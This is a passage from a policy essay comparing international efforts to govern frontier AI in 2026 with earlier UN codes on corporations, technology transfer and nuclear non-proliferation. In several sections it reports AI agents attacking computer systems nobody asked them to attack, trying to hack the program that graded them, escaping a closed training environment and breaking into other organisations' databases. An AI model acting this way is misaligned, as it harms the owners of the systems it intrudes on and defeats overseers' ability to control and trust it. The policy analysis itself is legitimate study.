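It is unclear whether the old dispute over state-owned firms will return. China's best-known developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, are private companies, so China has less reason than the Soviet Union had to demand an exemption for state-owned firms. None of the proposals above includes such an exemption. Western negotiators might still argue that private ownership means little in China, where a 2017 law requires every organisation to support state intelligence work.

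The harder argument would probably be about governments' own AI projects. China's new organisation in Shanghai covers only civilian AI, and the Council of Europe's convention leaves out national defence. If a limit on capability also exempted military AI, a government could train a more powerful model for its army than any company could train for its customers. The United States and China would both have reason to want that exemption, whereas in the 1980s only the socialist countries wanted theirs.

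### How long the opportunity might last

The incidents of 2026 did much to prompt the current interest in limits, as ITT's conduct did much to prompt the corporate code. The incident that alarmed Amodei most involved a group of OpenAI's agents, which attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. In September, OpenAI paused some of its work after an agent escaped from a closed training environment.

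Commercial interests could end this openness quickly. By late September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could exceed $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could make safety decisions with confidence. New shareholders may be less patient, and a company that falls behind may turn against a limit it once supported.

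Public concern about transnational corporations faded partly because no similar scandal followed the ITT affair. More capable AI could cause more serious incidents, so pressure for rules might return even if the current opportunity passes. The permanent loss of interest that ended the corporate code may therefore not recur with AI.

### Competition for the industry

Developing countries gave up on the corporate code partly because they were competing for foreign factories. Governments are already competing for AI, and this time the companies' home countries are among the keenest competitors. In July 2025 President Trump ordered support for exports of complete packages of American AI technology, according to VOA's *Trump Advances US Leadership in AI*. The EU has delayed part of its AI Act.

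It may do more damage than before, because a home government that limits its developers could lose military and economic advantages as well as jobs. But a frontier developer cannot move as easily as a shoe factory. It needs huge numbers of advanced chips, and the United States controls their export, so the US government could probably impose limits without driving its companies abroad.

### Danger at home

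The most important difference from the corporate code is that home countries also face the risks of frontier AI. ITT threatened the elected government of Chile, and nobody in Washington feared that it would do the same in the United States. By contrast, if an American AI system escapes control, many of the first computers it attacks are likely to be American. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

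This makes the problem more like the ozone layer, which rich countries could not protect alone. The comparison is only partial, because the United States could remove much of the danger by controlling its own companies and would need China's cooperation for most of the rest. It would need very little from the average member of the Group of 77, which had no part in building frontier models and could not stop their development.

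A government must also believe in the danger before it gives anything up. If American officials think the greatest risk is that China takes the lead, the same facts give them a reason to go faster. People who disagree about how likely AI is to escape control will therefore also disagree about whether the United States can do without an agreement. Someone who thinks careful companies can manage the risk will see racing as a tolerable alternative.

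### Two rivals

The Western countries coordinated their positions on the corporate code and could reject it together. The two main home countries of frontier AI developers are rivals. Each would expect the other to cheat on a global limit, and either could make the limit pointless by staying out.

Rivals can still reach agreements. In December 1987, while the talks on the corporate code were barely moving, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to destroy their land-based intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Each let the other's inspectors visit its bases. It helped that they did not have to convince a hundred other governments, that each side was giving up weapons that frightened the other, and that inspectors could count missiles. An AI agreement could have the first two advantages. It is doubtful that inspectors could count AI models, since a copy fits on a few disks, but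 they could at least find the data centres needed to train one.

In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small beginning that Amodei welcomes in a footnote. He also wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports to China while it seeks cooperation on safety. These two aims may conflict, because the Chinese government would probably ask for an end to the restrictions in return for its cooperation.

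### Developers who ask for rules

The International Chamber of Commerce's conditions for the corporate code included no duties for private companies, but some AI developers now ask for them. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests of advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November he was proposing a law that would also require outside evaluators and limit how fast AI could improve itself. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards.

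Critics suspect that such rules would protect the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself and observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Companies' promises also warrant caution. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's leaders dismissed safety warnings from inside the company, months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

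AI developers' support for limits could be useful even if it is self-interested. American companies backed an international rule against bribery because US law already prohibited them from paying bribes and they wanted their competitors to face the same restriction. A developer that has paused its own work has a similar motive. But the support is narrow, and a developer can sincerely want limits while opposing a UN body that enforces them. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify an inspector or penalty, and Amodei would begin with democratic countries and turn to China last.

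### A faster technology

The corporate code's drafters could work slowly because a mine or a telephone company changed little between 1977 and 1983, but AI models change between negotiating sessions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly. The WHO's baby milk code took about 19 months from the first meeting to the vote, which is longer than the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei fears a group of agents could become able to take over much of the internet.

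A fixed number in a treaty could therefore be useless by the time governments ratified it, and it might also measure the wrong thing. If negotiators had agreed on a limit for loss in early 2024, it would have missed the models OpenAI released that September, which gained much of their ability from reinforcement learning. Kinniment and colleagues add that abilities are getting harder to measure.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer offers a partial solution. Its parties can tighten limits on chemicals already covered without writing and ratifying a new treaty, and if they cannot reach consensus, a large majority can decide for all of them. An AI agreement could work the same way, with technical experts proposing new measures each year. But governments would have to accept limits before knowing how strict they would be, and most have not been willing to go that far for AI.

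### What OpenAI's proposal would need

OpenAI's proposal is the best one to test against the earlier negotiations, because it is narrow and a large developer supports it. American companies could agree to it as a promise fairly soon, but it could become a rule that also restrained Chinese developers only if several conditions were met that are not met yet.

The leaders would first have to gain more from the limit than they lost. Suppose an American company reaches the limit six months ahead of a Chinese one, then spends nine months proving that its safeguards work. The Chinese company reaches the limit during that time, so the American company loses its lead before it may proceed. It would accept this only if it feared an accident more than losing its lead. The Chinese company gets a better deal because it catches up, provided it also stops at the limit. If it does not stop, it will be three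 months ahead when the American company resumes.

China's outside option would thus be to keep training while the Americans waited. The proposal would work only if that option became less attractive. This might happen after a serious accident in China, or if large markets refused to buy models from developers that ignored the limit, as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it. The proposal currently includes no such trade penalty. Public disapproval helped get foreign bribery outlawed in Europe, but it would have less influence on the Chinese government, which controls much of the country's public debate.

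The limit would have to cover more measures than perplexity, but not many more. Kaplan's objections suggest that companies would soon learn to get around a single number. Yet each new measure gives negotiators another threshold to dispute, and the corporate code shows that a text that tries to cover everything can fail. Two or three measures, with a procedure for replacing them, might be manageable.

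Inspectors would also have to check the results without acting as judges or spies. METR's work at Anthropic suggests how to do this, because the assessors could publish their main conclusions while keeping most of the evidence secret. Inspectors could likewise report only whether a company had crossed the limit. Governments would have to trust that answer without seeing the reasons for it, so each would probably insist on helping to choose the inspectors. American companies would also need legal permission to slow down together.

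Most developing countries would not need to sign at first, because so few companies can build frontier models. The exceptions are countries with enough electricity and chips to host a large training run, since a developer could move its work there to escape the limit. These countries would have real bargaining power, which very few of them had over the corporate code.

The American part of this seems achievable, since two of the leading developers already favour limits and the Accord gives them a place to discuss one. The Chinese part depends on the two governments. The White House has rejected global governance of AI but has agreed to a hotline with Beijing, and it would probably find a limit negotiated directly with China easier to accept than one from the UN.

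## Sharing AI technology compared with the technology code

A limit on frontier developers would not give developing countries any of the technology they ask for. Their request for technology is closer to the subject of UNCTAD's technology code. But "AI technology" can mean several things, and some leave the buyer much more dependent than others.

### What a supplier could provide

A country can buy chips, or rent time on chips in someone else's data centre. A developer can supply a model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Training data is also worth sharing, especially in languages with little text online. The know-how for training a model includes selecting data, keeping thousands of chips working together and rescuing a training run that goes wrong. Most customers, however,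 only use a hosted model. They send questions over the internet and receive answers, while the model stays on the supplier's computers.

The 1985 draft code's definition of technology transfer covered systematic knowledge but not "the mere sale or mere lease of goods". UNCTAD's list of the main cases included know-how in the form of plans, instructions, formulae and training, and the knowledge needed to install and use bought or leased equipment.

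| What the supplier provides | Would the 1985 definition cover it? | What the buyer has left if the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No, though it would cover teaching the buyer to install and run them | The chips, without support |
| Rented computing time | Probably not, because it resembles a lease | Work already finished |
| Model weights | Probably, if the buyer may adapt them | A working copy, but no later versions |
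| Training data | Perhaps, if supplied with the knowledge to use it | A copy |
| Know-how | Yes | The knowledge |
| Use of a hosted model | Probably not, because the buyer gets answers and not the knowledge behind them | Past answers |

Model weights are the hardest case to classify. They fit the code's definition of technology transfer in that they let the buyer provide a service, such as translation. But they don't reveal how the developer trained the model, so the buyer could use them for years without learning to make a better one. A licence to adapt the weights, with technical documentation, seems close enough to what the drafters had in mind, while permission to run a sealed copy is more like a lease.

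### Suppliers' terms

Some clauses in AI suppliers' standard terms resemble those in the technology contracts that Andean officials reviewed around 1970. In 2025 OpenAI's terms of use forbade customers to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". The companies want to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one.

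Suppose a Kenyan firm pays a hosted model to write 100,000 answers in Swahili, trains a small model on them and sells it to local banks. If the banks would otherwise have bought from the original supplier, the firm has probably broken the supplier's ban on using its model's answers to train a competing one. The ban resembles the restrictions on research among the code's fourteen practices, and it fails the development test because it stops a local firm from building on what it bought. Under the competition test, one supplier's ban would matter little if the firm could train on a rival's answers instead, but the leading American suppliers have similar bans. The suppliers can reasonably reply that a company will invest less in its models if customers can copy much of the result for the price of a subscription.

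Regional limits are less like the old contract terms. The Andean export bans restricted where a buyer could sell its products, whereas regional limits restrict who may buy, and the code never required a company to sell to anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic sell only in listed countries, which do not include China. In September 2025 Anthropic also began refusing to sell to companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned by firms from excluded places.

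Some AI products are also tied to one cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power. Under an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, certain products that OpenAI developed with other companies would be "exclusive to Azure", Microsoft's cloud. The comparison with the code's provision on tying is only partly fair, because a hosted model has to run on someone's computers, and Anthropic sells its models through several clouds. The draft code's provision on "unpackaging" may be more useful. Under it, a supplier would give a buyer who asked separate information about each part of the offer, as far as practicable. An AI supplier could likewise state separate prices for the model and the computing.

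Rights over user data look a little like grant-backs, in which a buyer must hand its improvements to the supplier, though few users' conversations with an AI contain anything like a technical improvement. OpenAI and Anthropic may train on conversations from consumer accounts unless the user opts out. Their business terms restrict training more tightly, and Anthropic's stated in 2025 that it "may not train models on Customer Content". A health ministry with a business contract keeps control of its data, while a nurse with a free account may give some of it away. Consumer users aren't paid for their data, but they can still share the same text with anyone. The Group of 77's wording on grant-backs might just cover the consumer terms, but the Western wording would not, because the terms are not exclusive.

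Most of these clauses apply to hosted models, which the code's definition probably left out. Negotiators who wanted to revive the list of fourteen practices would first have to write a new definition.

### Export controls

The fourteen practices also did not cover a supplier cutting off its service. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US gov't lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* explains that some researchers had feared people could use such models to get around cybersecurity measures.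 A small group of American security firms regained access after two weeks, and the government lifted the order on 30 June.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the American use of export controls. The order also showed how dependent users of hosted models are on their providers. A Peruvian paint factory whose foreign supplier withdrew in 1980 could keep making paint, but a company that had built its products on Fable 5 lost the model overnight. In India, the order prompted calls for more domestic AI.

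The United States has also extended its chip controls. In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to stop restricted customers from using American chips remotely through data centres in third countries. Data centres now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also require a licence, because of the risk that they will end up in China.

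The licence requirement for those five countries has an exception for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Brazil without the new licence, as long as the exporter reports the sale. A Brazilian company must apply for a licence to buy the same chips. The exception makes sense if the aim is to stop smuggling, since Washington can supervise American companies more easily. It also favours the arrangement that developing countries complained about in the 1970s, in which a foreign company owns the plant and the host country supplies the site.

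The technology code would not have prevented any of this, because one of its agreed principles was respect for states' sovereignty, including "the requirements of foreign policy and national security". One proposed title for chapter 4 called for the "exclusion of political discrimination", which would have suited the socialist countries because Western export controls were aimed at them. China now calls for a non-discriminatory business environment for a similar purpose.

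The US government also wants other countries to buy American AI. When it announced the November rule, BIS repeated that the United States promotes "the global adoption of American technology". Buyers therefore have to weigh the quality of American AI against the chance that the US government will restrict it at short notice.

### Money and shared computing

The UN's main proposal is a Global Fund for AI, with initial funding of $1 billion to $3 billion. The Secretary-General described it in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which sorts countries into five tiers, from tier 0, where they lack reliable electricity, usable data and usually a national AI strategy, to tier 4, where they train large models. The fund would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years by paying for skills,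 data, a national strategy and a minimum level of computing power, partly through cloud services.

Both the aim and the sum are modest. The UN classes 92 countries as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small island states. If the fund divided its money equally among them, each would receive between $11 million and $33 million. This could pay for a training centre and some rented computing, but not for a frontier model.

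Even this money has been slow to arrive. In New Delhi in February 2026, António Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which he called "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company" (UN News, 2026). Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported that he was still promising recommendations for the fund in July, and in November the fund remained a proposal.

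The Secretary-General's report suggests that technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions, or 1 to 5 cents on a $100 purchase. It cites Unitaid, a health agency that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. Governments required airlines to collect that charge, but a technology company could decline to donate and let its competitors pay.

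African institutions have announced larger sums. A 2025 summit resolved to create a $60 billion fund, but the United Nations found that several such announcements did not clearly identify a funding source. *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a former president of the African Development Bank has proposed a $10 billion fund as part of a $50 billion plan. The bank and the UN Development Programme have gone further with a separate initiative, which will start in five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*).

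Plans for shared computing are at a similar stage. More than twenty countries, including China, have nominated centres for a UN network that would exchange expertise. President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly in September that every region should have its own computing power and language models, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). China also offers capacity-building through its new organisation in Shanghai.

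The UN's scientific panel on AI thinks buildings and chips may not be the best first investment for countries developing AI capacity. In a brief published in November, summarised in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel found that data can be reused more widely than anything else countries invest in, yet receives the least investment. A country can adapt an open model at modest cost with rented computing and carefully chosen local data. Local testing also matters, because many models perform much worse in African languages than in English or French. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* adds that users can get around safety protections more easily in some less common languages.

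### What open weights change

At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese and a few months behind the leading closed ones. That lag makes little difference to a farm advice service or a translator of medical leaflets, but it may matter a great deal to a bank whose attackers have a newer model than its security staff.

Open weights remove several of the restrictions that come with hosted models. The Kenyan firm could download a model, adapt it to Swahili and sell the result, and no foreign government could switch it off. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that explicitly allowed distillation. Other licences are narrower, such as Meta's for Llama 4 that year, which withheld rights to its multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from companies based in the European Union.

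The firm would still need chips to run the model, and the United States controls the export of the best ones. The firm would also have no right to the next version. The draft technology code called for contracts to give buyers access to improvements for an agreed period, where appropriate. Firms that download a model get no such promise. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, users would fall further behind each month.

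So a country that relies on open weights depends on foreign developers only when it wants a better model, not every day as it would with a hosted service. Developing countries got this improvement without negotiating for it, so they have no means of insisting that it continue.

### The nuclear exchange

The best-known exchange of technology for safety commitments is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In Article IV, the parties recognised an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and agreed to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information".

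In May 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. In 1978 they published guidelines that urged restraint in exporting plants for uranium enrichment and plutonium reprocessing, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for bombs. The group later grew, and it tightened its rules again after inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had run a secret weapons programme. From 1992 a country without nuclear weapons had to accept inspection of all its nuclear activities before it could make major new purchases.

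Many developing countries objected that a group of suppliers had narrowed a treaty right without consulting the buyers. Their complaint became stronger in 2008, when the suppliers exempted India from the 1992 rule. India had kept its weapons and had not signed the treaty, but it could now import reactors and fuel on terms meant only for countries that gave up such weapons.

The suppliers had good reasons for caution. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, copied designs for enrichment centrifuges while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Sharing that kind of equipment more freely would probably have led to more nuclear-armed states.

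The treaty has nevertheless lasted, and nearly every country belongs to it. Many members probably valued their neighbours' promises not to build bombs more than access to nuclear technology. An AI agreement might offer a small country little such reassurance, because its neighbours are unlikely to be training frontier models. Access to AI technology would then have to be a larger part of the bargain.

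Article IV promised exchange in general terms, with no list of equipment and no fund to pay for it. Once the suppliers became alarmed, they could restrict sales and still claim to be respecting the treaty. An AI agreement with similar wording would be even easier to narrow, because developers find new dangers with almost every generation of models. Nuclear suppliers could sell a reactor without an enrichment plant, but an AI model uses the same weights to answer questions about crop diseases and about dangerous viruses. A company that hosts the model can try to block the answers about dangerous viruses.

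International agreements often make only vague promises to transfer technology. UNCTAD's *Compendium of International Arrangements on Transfer of Technology* (2001) counted more than 80 international instruments with provisions on technology transfer and found that most of them required only "best efforts". The Montreal Protocol was a rare exception because it tied developing countries' obligations to the help they received. An AI agreement could do the same by letting a country suspend its safety commitments if its promised access to AI technology stopped.

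### Whether sharing spreads danger

People who want to restrict sharing point out that nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, and that users with modest skills can retrain an open model to ignore its safeguards. At the Security Council in September 2026, France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to get, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Even a trustworthy government might have its copy of a model stolen. On this view, hosted access is safer because the supplier can watch for misuse and close an account.

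Supporters of wider sharing reply that concentrating the technology is dangerous too. The worst incidents of 2026 involved the leading American companies' own systems. The Center on International Cooperation reports that in July OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database of health statistics. Countries without the technology were exposed to these systems but could do little to examine them. The UN's scientific panel warned that poorer countries risk being unable to "build, inspect, or audit" the systems they depend on, according to The Next Web (2026). Defenders against cyberattacks also need good models, but in June the American government restored access for American security firms while foreign ones waited.

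Supporters and opponents of sharing are partly arguing about different technology. Almost everything in the UN's plans for capacity-building, such as local data, training and small models for clinics and farms, would do very little to help anyone build a weapon. The scientific panel thinks countries that build capacity this way can avoid many of the risks. The argument against sharing is much stronger for the weights of the newest frontier models, which most developing countries would struggle to run anyway. The difficult cases are the best open-weight models, which can do what frontier models could do some months earlier. Whether sharing them is acceptable depends on how quickly defenders can fix the weaknesses that each new generation of models exposes.

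### Access in return for safety

In 2024 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", an exchange modelled partly on nuclear diplomacy. The leading AI countries would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI and withhold the means of building dangerous systems from countries that did not join.

No government has made such an offer, but some have begun to discuss parts of one. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, Guterres called for talks on a framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, independent evaluation and support to help every country apply them. He did not make the support conditional on joining. Under Macron's plan, the buyers would set the conditions. In a video message to the summit, he proposed that companies should have to accept safety principles to gain access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks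 On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, also wanted conditions on suppliers. She agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign model in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said. Barbados alone would have little power to impose such conditions on a frontier developer, which would lose very little by not selling there.

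Developing countries together have a larger market. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that 16.2 per cent of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI between April and June 2026, compared with 28.8 per cent in the North. The South probably already has more users because many more people live there. But those users have less money to spend, and many are in China and use Chinese models, so American companies could give up some of these markets without much loss.

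Some countries have more specific things to offer, such as cheap electricity and land for data centres, minerals that chip makers need, or text and speech in languages that models handle badly. A country can withhold electricity or ore indefinitely, but developers need to obtain a language data set only once, as with the virus samples in the Pandemic Agreement.

Malaysia, Singapore and the other countries in the November rule can now offer the United States help it wants in finding out where chips go. Malaysia, for example, could agree to inspect its data centres and report who rents large amounts of computing. In return, the United States could grant licences automatically and promise 90 days' notice before restricting them, except in an emergency. The United States would be more likely to catch smugglers, and Malaysian companies could plan their investments. The same inspectors might one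 day check compliance with a limit on AI training. So far, the United States has imposed the licences without offering such terms, presumably because it expects to get most of what it wants by refusing chips.

Any of these countries might do better in a separate deal with Washington or Beijing than in a joint negotiation. Host governments reasoned the same way when they signed bilateral investment treaties. If the countries with chips to track or electricity to sell make separate deals, Barbados and most of the poorest countries will have little besides their votes to bargain with at the UN.
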